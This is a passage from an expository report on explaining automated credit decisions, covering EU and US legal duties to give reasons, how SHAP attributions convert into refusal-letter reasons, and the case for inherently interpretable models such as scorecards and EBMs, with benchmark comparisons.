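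"Actually applied" in effect requires an explanation to be faithful, although the Court gave no test for faithfulness. The Vienna court had asked whether the company must at least disclose the influence of each input on the rating, which is close to the definition of an attribution. The Court did not adopt that as a minimum, but suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result.

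Direct queries answer that question, but Shapley values do not, as in the loan example. A short list of top factors may also tell an applicant too little about which data the company used. If the model has thirty inputs and the letter lists four, she learns nothing about the other twenty-six. Even a full list of scores can give zero to an input that the model uses. A list of inputs and two or three reruns of the model would serve her better.

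Companies often respond to such requests by claiming a trade secret. The Court held that such a company must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests case by case. EU law therefore does not allow an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An authority can thus obtain material that an applicant may never see. The Vienna court's expert had wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which that value stays the same, along with a year of other scores for comparison. An authority that wanted to verify a SHAP explanation would also need the background records.

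The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court had already read this condition broadly in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

### The AI Act and the consumer credit directive

The EU's AI Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer, here the lender, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, with the help of available interpretation tools, and to override it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

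A provider could offer SHAP charts as one of those interpretation tools, since the Act does not specify what a tool must achieve. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy from the system, but not from explanations of it. In an experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, some kinds of Shapley explanation raised reviewers' confidence without reliably improving their accuracy. A chart with that effect would undermine the human oversight that Article 14 requires, even if the chart's attributions were correct.

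Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. If a lender bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly harms an applicant, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer overruled or added to the system's score, an attribution for the score covers only part of what she can ask about. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

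An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements for uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, but it depends on the same classification of systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

The new consumer credit directive applies from 20 November 2026 through the national laws that implement it. When a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their view and ask the lender to review the decision. "Involves" is a lower threshold than the GDPR's "solely", so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve each result. The directive doesn't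 specify a method for producing the explanation and, like the AI Act, sets no measure of its accuracy.

### Principal reasons in American lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending in the United States, and Regulation B implements it. A lender that refuses a consumer's completed application must notify her within 30 days and either state its reasons or tell her that she can request them. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the statement to be specific and indicate the principal reasons. Citing internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

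Official comments accompany the rule, and ECOA shields a lender that follows them in good faith from liability. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* contains the parts that matter most for attributions:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- It must give the actual reason even if the applicant may not see the connection with creditworthiness. The example is "age of automobile".
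- It need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is acceptable.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help her.

Under these comments, faithfulness matters more than plausibility, since a lender can't replace a strange but true reason with one that sounds sensible. The comments require less than the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case, because the lender need not explain in the letter what would have changed the result.

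*Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Collazo, 2021) quotes the legislative history of lenders' duty to explain adverse credit decisions. Congress expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate, and that rejected applicants would learn where their credit status was deficient. A feature attribution may serve neither purpose well, because a lender can pick one that looks harmless and the attribution scores do not show applicants what to change.

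### Withdrawn circulars and the 2026 amendment

The CFPB applied this duty to machine learning in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender is not excused because its algorithm is too complex to explain. It noted in a footnote that post-hoc methods approximate the model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. In Circular 2023-03, it concluded that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if the listed reasons do not specifically and accurately identify the principal reasons.

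The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among dozens of documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the Bureau said it would issue guidance only where guidance was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It also said that it was cutting enforcement back to what statutes require, and that it saw no reason for anyone to have relied on non-binding documents. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, responded the next day with *Continued Vitality of 67 Withdrawn CFPB Guidance Documents*.

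The legal duty remains because it comes from the regulation and its official comments, which the notice did not change. A lender that sends inaccurate reasons still breaks the rule. But the most direct federal instruction to lenders to validate post-hoc explanations is gone, along with much of the threat of CFPB enforcement. Other federal regulators also oversee lenders, and applicants can sue under ECOA themselves.

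The April 2026 amendments to Regulation B affect discrimination audits more than refusal letters. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the final rule removed the "effects test" and stated that ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives the effective date as 21 July 2026. Under the amended regulation, an auditor who finds only that a proxy lowers one group's approval rate has not found a breach. The other amendments concern the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, so the duty to give principal reasons remains.

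### Guidance for supervisors and the firms they oversee

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the guidance that American banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the two other main federal bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The full text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

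The guidance mentions explanation only once, where the agencies write that for some models, "interpretability measures" or benchmarking against other models may be more practical than evaluating the model's theoretical construction. They don't name a measure or say how accurate it should be. A validator could therefore present a SHAP chart as evidence that a credit model is sound, and the guidance offers no standard for rejecting it.

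Other parts of the guidance give the validator better grounds. They call for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent experts with enough standing in the bank to change things. Recomputing the scores with her own background data at least begins to meet that requirement, while only reading the developers' charts does not. The principles also apply to models that a bank buys, even if the vendor withholds the code, and sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance.

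The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. It covers other AI models, so a gradient boosting model that scores applicants is in scope, but a language model that reads their bank statements is not. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI. The bulletin also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

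In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has set expectations for model risk since May 2024, mainly for banks with approval to use their own models to calculate capital. It lists interpretability and explainability among the factors a bank may consider when judging a model's complexity. A less explainable model can therefore receive closer scrutiny, but the statement doesn't require a particular method or a minimum quality of explanation.

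*Managing explanations*, a 2025 staff paper from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, describes the inaccuracy and instability of popular methods such as SHAP and LIME. It suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model in return for better performance if the bank manages the risks. The paper's advice to authorities is not binding.

In February 2026, Sheh gave a more technical account to a book club of the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners, speaking in a personal capacity. In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, Sheh (2026) classified SHAP as "post-hoc rationalization", an explanation that justifies a single output and only has to be consistent with the model's observed behaviour. A slight change in the inputs can invalidate such an explanation. He distinguishes it from a "teaching" explanation, which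 lets someone predict the model's behaviour over some range of inputs.

His main example is a model that uses age and height. To explain its output for a one-year-old, SHAP runs the model on one-year-olds of every height in the training data, including six feet. Because adult heights are more common in the data, the outputs for these impossible babies get more weight than the output for a two-foot baby. A regulator can use this example to explain the marginal rule's problem with impossible records to an insurer.

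Sheh also asked his audience whether they could define a good or a bad SHAP plot, and whether they would judge one differently if they learned it came from a different kind of model. A regulator who can't answer these questions has no basis for approving a plot. His alternatives include models that people can read and versions of SHAP restricted to real records. He also suggests considering only very high SHAP values, which is weaker advice because a decisive feature can score zero.

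### How a lender turns scores into reasons

Of these rules, only the comments on Regulation B come close to specifying a calculation. They describe two acceptable ways for a lender to choose the reasons it gives when it refuses someone credit based on a scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a reference group and reports the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short. The two methods differ in the reference group, which is either all applicants or only those whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. Lenders may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

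For a model that adds up one function $g_i$ per factor, such as a scorecard, this calculation is the same as SHAP under the marginal rule:

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[g_i(X_i)\bigr]$$

The first term is the applicant's points on the factor, and the second is the reference group's average. So choosing a reference group is the same as choosing background data, and the choice affects the letter. In the next table, higher points are better and the pass mark is 150.

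| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 70 | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| Debt | 35 | 60 | 58 | 25 | 23 |
| Time at address | 10 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Time in job | 20 | 25 | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 105 | 175 | 155 | 70 | 50 |

If the lender gives three reasons, it names payment history, debt and time at address under one method, and debt, payment history and time in job under the other. Both letters comply, and an auditor can't call either wrong, but she can check that the lender chose one method in advance and applies it to everyone.

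With a more complex model, the lender usually computes the attributions against its reference group, discards the features that helped the applicant, combines features that amount to the same reason, ranks the rest and attaches a standard phrase to each of the top few. The scores never appear in the letter, so an error matters legally only if it changes which factors the letter lists.

### Where the conversion fails

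The regulation's methods require a separate number of points for each factor. The loan model doesn't have these numbers because it has 30 joint points, so they have to come from Shapley values, which rank the factors differently depending on the background. When the background is all four kinds of applicant, the missed payment ranks first. When it is the approved applicants closest to the cutoff, who have a missed payment and no debt, the missed payment scores 0 and debt is the only reason left.

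A lender that used this second background would send a letter naming only debt. But without the missed payment the applicant would have scored 10 and got the loan, so it is hard to deny that the missed payment was a principal reason, and the comments forbid leaving one out. The lender could reply that it followed an accepted method by comparing her with applicants who passed. The comments do not settle the dispute, because their test of "substantially similar" results has nothing to compare with when the model does not assign points to each factor.

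A lender can catch this error by setting each factor in turn to a favourable value and rerunning the model. Using values from the same reference group would not help, because everyone in it has a missed payment.

The choice of value function can lead to a plainer breach of the rule. Under the conditional rule, a feature that the model never uses can get a positive score. If that feature reached the top four, the letter would name a factor that the lender did not score, which the comments do not allow. This cannot happen under the marginal rule when the software computes it exactly, which is a strong reason to prefer that rule for refusal letters, whatever faults it has in other uses.

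Combining features can also change the letter. Suppose an applicant's attributions towards refusal are 9 for a missed payment, 8 for income, 7.5 for length of credit history, 7 for recent applications, and 6, 5 and 5 for three columns about credit card balances. The top four columns leave out card balances. If the lender first adds the three balance columns together, card balances score 16 and lead the list, while recent applications drop out.

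Sampling error affects the letter in the same way. The German Credit applicant whose top three factors changed completely between runs could have received two different letters, both of which would meet the requirement to name only scored factors. The legal question would be which factors were principal. A lender could run the calculation until the top four factors stop changing. If several factors are truly tied, it could name more than four, since the comments set no maximum.

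Some refusals do not come from the model. Many lenders first apply fixed rules, for example against a past bankruptcy, and the comments require the lender to disclose the factor behind an automatic denial. If an applicant passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then turned her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If her score fell into a grey band and the officer's assessment led to the refusal, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. A system that attaches the model's top four SHAP features to every refusal will get these cases wrong, even if the SHAP values are faithful to the model.

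An input can also be too broad to serve as a reason. For example, an attribution may rank a credit score from an outside agency as the most important input to a lender's model. The letter would then name an input accurately without showing whether late payments or heavy borrowing lay behind the score. Under the comments, passing on the key factors behind a credit score does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the refusal. If the lender refused the applicant because her credit report shows delinquent debts, the letter must mention them. An attribution that treats the outside score as one feature cannot supply that reason.

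Missing data creates a conflict between accuracy and another rule in the comments. Some tree models treat a blank field as information, so a blank for income can raise an applicant's predicted risk and get the largest attribution. But the comments don't let a lender give missing information as the reason for a refusal if it had enough data to decide. The most faithful attribution then identifies a reason the lender isn't allowed to state. The lender might comply by writing "income", because the comments don't require it to explain how income counted against the applicant. She would probably conclude that she earns too little, when supplying the figure might have changed the result.

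## Inherently interpretable models as the alternative

A lender can avoid much of the work of turning attributions into reasons by using an inherently interpretable model, whose calculation is simple enough for a person to read. The auditor can then examine the model directly, without a second method to describe it. Such a model may be less accurate, and researchers disagree about how often this happens.

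### Scorecards, small trees and additive models

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, and says that no single definition of them fits every field. Such a model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or keeps it consistent with expert knowledge, for example by ensuring that predicted risk never falls as debt rises. For tabular data, a model's shortness is often a good measure of its interpretability, because people can handle only about seven items at once.

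Rudin reproduces a scorecard that adds up points to estimate the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests and one for an age of 18 to 24, and subtracts one for an age of 40 or over. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, which means a risk of 26.9%, and a reader can see from the points that age accounts for the whole difference.

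A decision tree asks a series of questions. The loan model's decisions fit in two: does the applicant have a missed payment, and if so, does she have high debt? Algorithms can search for short trees and rule lists by minimising

$$\frac{\text{number of misclassified records}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule must correct the predictions for at least 1% of the training records to be included. One such search, on records from Broward County, Florida, took under a minute and produced a list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

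A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the points with curves or steps, one function per feature, and may add functions of two features:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a starting value. A scorecard is the special case where every $f_i$ is a short table of points and there are no pair terms. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its functions by boosting small trees, as a gradient boosting model does, but each tree may use only one feature or one pair. The software can therefore add all the trees for debt into a single curve and plot it.

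*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) separates inherently interpretable models that a person can work through from start to finish, such as small trees, from those that a person can read one part at a time, such as linear models and EBMs. Nobody can keep thirty EBM curves in mind at once, but an auditor can check the curve for debt without looking at the others, provided that the model has no pair terms that include debt.

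### Reading a refusal from the terms

The loan model is a GAM with one pair term. It starts at 0 and adds 10 for high debt, 20 for a missed payment, and another 30 when both are present. The refused applicant has both, so the score is 10 + 20 + 30 = 60, above the cutoff of 50. The lender can report this breakdown without background data or a random sample, and a second auditor will get the same numbers.

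The same three numbers also give the score without the debt, which is 20 because the first and third terms disappear. Shapley values merge the pair term into the other two, so a reader cannot recover this score from them. In a GAM that predicts a probability, the terms usually add up to the log-odds, so the reader has to convert the total to a probability.

### When SHAP recovers a model's own terms

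Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, worked out exactly how this merging happens. Once the value function is fixed, any model splits into a starting value, one part per feature, one part per pair, and so on up to a part for all the features together. The Shapley value of feature $i$ then collects an equal share of every part that involves it:

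$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots + \frac{1}{d}\, f_{\text{all}}$$

Each part is evaluated at the person's own values. If the background is an applicant with neither factor, the loan model's parts are 10, 20 and 30, so debt gets 10 plus half of 30, which is 25. If the background is all four kinds of applicant in equal numbers, the parts are 12.5, 17.5 and 7.5, added to an average of 22.5. These parts give the scores of 16.25 and 21.25 reported earlier.

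The formula also explains why Létoffé and colleagues found an attribution of zero for a feature that by itself determined the output. That feature's own part is 0.25, and its pair with the other feature contributes −0.5, half of which cancels the 0.25.

If a model has no terms that combine two or more features, the formula reduces to $f_i$. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that SHAP with the marginal rule then recovers each term minus its average over the background data, however strongly the features are correlated. With the conditional rule, this holds only if the features are independent, as the copied-feature example showed. They also ran Kernel SHAP with default settings on an additive model of US census data, and the scores for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

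If a model has pair terms, an extension of SHAP that also scores pairs recovers a correct additive form, but not necessarily the one the lender wrote down. In the example with equal numbers of the four types of applicant, it gives 12.5, 17.5 and 7.5, while the lender's table has 10, 20 and 30.

SHAP is therefore fully faithful to the models for which it is least needed. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that nobody can tell from individual Shapley values whether the model is additive, so the theorem doesn't help an auditor who receives only a list of scores.

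### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin's reasons are that post-hoc explanations are not fully faithful, that an interpretable model need not be less accurate, and that high-stakes decisions require faithfulness.

Rudin supports the first premise by arguing that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, so the model would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its reader doesn't know when. Her main example is COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through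 its correlation with age and criminal history.

The best reply is that this reasoning applies to a second model built to imitate the first, whereas a Shapley value summarizes the model's outputs. An exact summary can be correct without being complete, as an average is. Rudin partly accepts this, since she suggests calling such results "summary statistics" instead of explanations. But the reply only defends the correctness of the calculation. As the impossibility theorems showed, an auditor still can't learn from the summary how the model treats a slightly different applicant.

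The second premise is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the simple models exposed errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. She also reports that the Florida rule list, which uses only age, sex and prior offences, has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

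Neither case settles whether interpretable models can be as accurate as complex ones. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, so a model that matches it may not match a well-trained black box. And once a readable model has exposed errors in the data, a developer can train a complex model on the corrected data. The developer would then have to measure whether a gap in accuracy remains.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that a single wrong decision may be too many when the stakes are high, unlike in low-stakes uses such as online advertising. Rudin adds that complexity causes practical harms. COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and a judge who can't see inside it may not know that. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of 130-answer questionnaires will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of the entries for a rule that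 needs three facts.

But high stakes also make wrong predictions more harmful. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and an interpretable model finds 85 of them while a black box finds 90. Choosing the interpretable model would miss five more patients. When the question is narrow, an auditor can also get a faithful answer from a black box by rerunning it with one feature changed. The third premise therefore supports Rudin's conclusion mainly where the second one holds. Her proposed rule has the same condition, since it would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

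### The accuracy premise on tabular data

The most useful current test is *TabArena*, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, each with 500 to 250,000 training records. They measure error by AUC for two classes, log-loss for more than two, and root mean squared error for numerical predictions. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a defaulter, above a randomly chosen negative one.

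Cheng, Gao and colleagues print the full 99-entry leaderboard in *TabAbax* (technical report, 31 October 2026). They built one of the entries, but other groups built those shown below. TabPFN-3 is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network that is pre-trained on many tables and predicts directly from a new dataset's records. LightGBM is a gradient boosting program.

| Method | Elo, all 51 datasets | Average gap to the best method, all 51 | Elo, 13 regression datasets | Average gap to the best method, 13 regression |
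|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3, default settings | 1,626 | 11.7% | 1,807 | 4.9% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,410 | 17.1% | 1,514 | 10.6% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,254 | 20.6% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 28.0% | 1,000 | 17.8% |
| Linear model, tuned | 988 | 33.8% | 435 | 38.7% |

"Tuned" here means that the software tried many settings and combined the resulting models. The *TabPFN-3* report (2026) defines both measures. Elo is a rating based on pairwise comparisons, where a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. The gap is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than a given method's, averaged over datasets.

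By the Elo figures, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, but the margins are much smaller than that suggests. If the average gaps applied to a single dataset, the EBM's error would be about 4% higher than LightGBM's. On a task where LightGBM has an AUC of 0.800, the EBM's would be roughly 0.791. On the regression datasets, the same calculation gives the EBM an error about 7% higher than LightGBM's and 14% higher than TabPFN-3's. Plain linear models do much worse, and EBMs close about four-fifths of the gap between linear models and LightGBM.

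The ratings also depend heavily on tuning. With default settings, LightGBM is rated 1,184 and XGBoost 1,209, both below the tuned EBM. A developer can therefore create part of the gap by comparing a carefully tuned black box with an untuned interpretable model, or just as easily favor the interpretable model by doing the reverse.

TabArena doesn't test the strongest part of Rudin's case, which concerns feature engineering, because Erickson and colleagues use each dataset's features as supplied. It also splits records at random, whereas a lender predicts how next year's applicants will behave. The tuned EBM isn't quite a readable model either, because ensembling software commonly averages the predicted probabilities of several additive models, and the result is not additive. Averaging their scores would give another additive model.

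Average results across datasets can also mislead a lender with only one dataset. According to *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), leaderboard totals hide models that are irreplaceable on particular datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) predicts that GAMs will generally remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate.

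Several studies report no gap. *GAM(L)A* (2022) found no significant performance difference between its additive models and random forests or XGBoost, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls EBMs competitive with both on standard datasets such as Adult Income. Finding no significant difference on a few datasets is weaker evidence than finding a consistent small difference across 51.

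Billa and colleagues compared nine interpretable methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 classification datasets. They included no black-box models, so the study can't test Rudin's premise, but it helps a lender choose among readable models. EBMs ranked first in both regression and classification. In classification, which includes credit decisions, the other methods performed too similarly to rank reliably, except for one weak method that came last. Optimal sparse trees were much smaller than ordinary trees and nearly as accurate. Forcing a model to be short took more computing, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax".

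These results support Rudin's claim that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability isn't inevitable, since interpretable models are the most accurate on some datasets. They also show that the trade-off is common. An additive model is typically a little less accurate than tuned boosting, and the gap is larger with the newest foundation models.

### A credit dataset

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, of which 15.2% ended in default within twelve months. A regularised logistic regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small, had an AUC of 0.734, and a neural network had an AUC of 0.792. In 100 pairs, each with one defaulter and one reliable borrower, the network would rank about six more pairs correctly than the regression.

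Few lenders would ignore that difference, but it is the gap between the simplest interpretable model and a black box. The study's other models were gradient boosting and neural networks, so it doesn't show how much of that gap an EBM would have closed.

The logistic regression also predicts probabilities poorly, which AUC does not measure. Its Brier score, the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 0.162, where lower is better. Predicting 15.2% for every applicant would score 0.152 × 0.848 = 0.129 in a sample with that default rate. The model ranks applicants usefully, but its probabilities are worse than a constant prediction, perhaps because the training data were rebalanced. An auditor can read every weight in such a model and still be misled about an applicant's risk.

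Readability did not make the model fair either. Although the inputs excluded sensitive attributes, the disadvantaged group's approval rate was 0.67 of the other group's under the logistic regression and 0.58 under the neural network. Adversarial debiasing, a training method that penalises a model when its outputs reveal group membership, gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, both better than the untreated logistic regression's. In this one lender's data, choosing the readable model as it stood would therefore have meant lower accuracy and less equal approval rates.

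### Images and text

Deep networks have a clear advantage over scorecards when the input is a photograph, a recording or a page of text, because a scorecard needs variables that are meaningful on their own, and a single pixel or letter is not. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, but maintains that developers can build some interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy, for example by making them reason from similar past cases.

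*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that, for language models, the choice Rudin described is no longer available in many fields: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes putting an interpretable model around the language model. In his example of eligibility for a state benefit, a language model reads the documents and extracts facts such as income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities that experts have specified, then draws the conclusion. A claimant could contest a particular fact or a particular link in the network.

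The proposal is an untested design, and Leonelli describes the step from text to variables as its most uncertain part. But an applicant can check that step against her own documents, which she can't do with an attribution over thousands of words. A lender could similarly use a language model to read bank statements and a scorecard to make the decision, although any error in the reading would then enter the scorecard as fact.

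Bordt and von Luxburg's formula formally relates SHAP explanations to the model, and the relationship is exact for additive models. Leonelli's further claim that no formal relationship exists is therefore too strong.

### What a readable model can still hide

An inherently interpretable model can be too large to read in full. A GAM with 20 features has 190 possible pairwise terms, and a decision tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 leaves. An auditor can still follow one applicant's path through the tree, which explains that decision exactly, but she can't check the whole tree for rules that shouldn't be there.

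Pair terms cause a subtler problem, because the developer can move points between them and the single terms. These two versions of the loan model give every applicant the same score:

| Term | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 10 | 25 |
| Missed payment | 20 | 35 |
| High debt without a missed payment | 0 | −15 |
| Missed payment without high debt | 0 | −15 |
| Both | 30 | 0 |

In version B, the refused applicant's file shows 25 points, 35 points and no joint effect. Someone who reads only the first two rows will think that debt alone adds 25 points, when it adds 10. Statisticians can select a single version, for instance by requiring each term to average zero over the data. The points then depend on which data the developer averages over, much as Shapley values depend on the background records.

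As with the copied feature, training can shift weight between correlated features. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared algorithms for fitting GAMs and found that they can lead to different conclusions about the same data. An algorithm that tends to use few features may give race no effect and shift the same bias onto postcode, making the model look unbiased. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) likewise notes that GAMs with similar accuracy can have very different curves. Each curve describes its own model exactly but is weak evidence about what drives defaults.

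A scorecard is fully interpretable only if all its inputs are, and engineered inputs can be hard to interpret. If a lender's scorecard gives 40 points for "customer segment 7", and a neural network assigns the segments, the auditor can see the points but not why the network put the applicant in that segment. An outside credit score creates the same problem.

Nor are the points causes. They answer the input question exactly, but like attributions they leave the action and origin questions open.

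### The two approaches compared on the audit claims

| Claim | Readable model | Black box with attributions |
|---|---|---|
| The model relied on an input | The terms show how, for every value of the input | An exact marginal score other than zero proves it for one person, but a zero is inconclusive |
| The model did not rely on a prohibited input | The model has no term for that input | Effects can cancel to zero, and the program code is better evidence |
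| These were the reasons for a decision | The points on each factor, with joint points listed separately | The ranking depends on the value function, the background and the sample |
| A change would have altered the result | Anyone with the scorecard can recalculate | The scores don't contain the answer, so the auditor has to rerun the model |

Neither approach deals with proxies, which the auditor has to look for with data on group membership.

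Reading an inherently interpretable model is clearly more repeatable than computing post-hoc attributions, because the model's terms don't change between readings. Retraining can change the terms, as it changes attributions, but an auditor can easily compare two versions of a scorecard by putting their tables of points side by side.

The difference in the work needed for checking is even larger. An auditor with a ten-factor scorecard can check a refusal by looking up ten numbers, while recomputing one applicant's SHAP scores can take about 100,000 model runs. She may not even need the scorecard. Suppose each factor has ten bands and the lender's system returns the total score. If the model only adds points, she can work out its output for every possible applicant from 91 queries: one starting record and nine changes to each factor. If it also has a term for every pair of factors, she needs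 3,736 queries. A model without such a restriction could give a different output for each of ten billion combinations. She can also test the lender's claim that the model only adds points by predicting its output for a few hundred random records and comparing the predictions with the actual outputs.

An auditor can examine a lender's interpretable model only if the lender gives her access to it. Rudin points out that COMPAS would probably count as an interpretable model if its owner published it. A simple formula that is kept secret is as opaque to a defendant as a neural network, so a rule that required interpretable models but not access to them would do little for people outside the firm.

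The US method for choosing the principal reasons in a refusal letter applies directly to a model that only adds points, once the lender has chosen a reference group. Pair terms, which assign points to two factors jointly, bring back the problem of how to rank those points. A lender can avoid this problem by leaving out pair terms and accepting any loss of accuracy, or by naming both factors when their joint term is large.

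### A readable model as a benchmark

A lender can measure the trade-off on its own data without settling the general dispute. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying a GAM, and only then more complex models, measuring carefully at each step. It cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the additional predictive power is worth having depends on the number of loans and the cost of each mistake.

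Rudin proposes prohibiting black boxes where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also suggests a weaker rule, under which an organisation that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to decide what counts as equal accuracy before a model can go into use.

A vendor asked to compare its black box with an interpretable model can also easily do so dishonestly. If it reports an untuned logistic regression as its only benchmark, it will exaggerate what the black box adds. Tuning raises the linear model's TabArena score from 861 to 988 and the EBM's from 1,192 to 1,254. An auditor should ask for at least one additive model that is tuned with the same effort, trained on the same cleaned data and tested on later applicants than those in the training data.

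If the lender deploys the black box anyway, the auditor can still use the scorecard as a benchmark by running both models on past applications and listing the people they treat differently. If the two agree on 95% of 10,000 applicants, the black box's extra complexity changed the decision for the other 500. Those are the cases to examine first, by changing features directly and, where the lender granted the loan, comparing the models' decisions with whether the borrower repaid. If the black box was right no more often than the scorecard in those cases, the lender has little reason to keep it.
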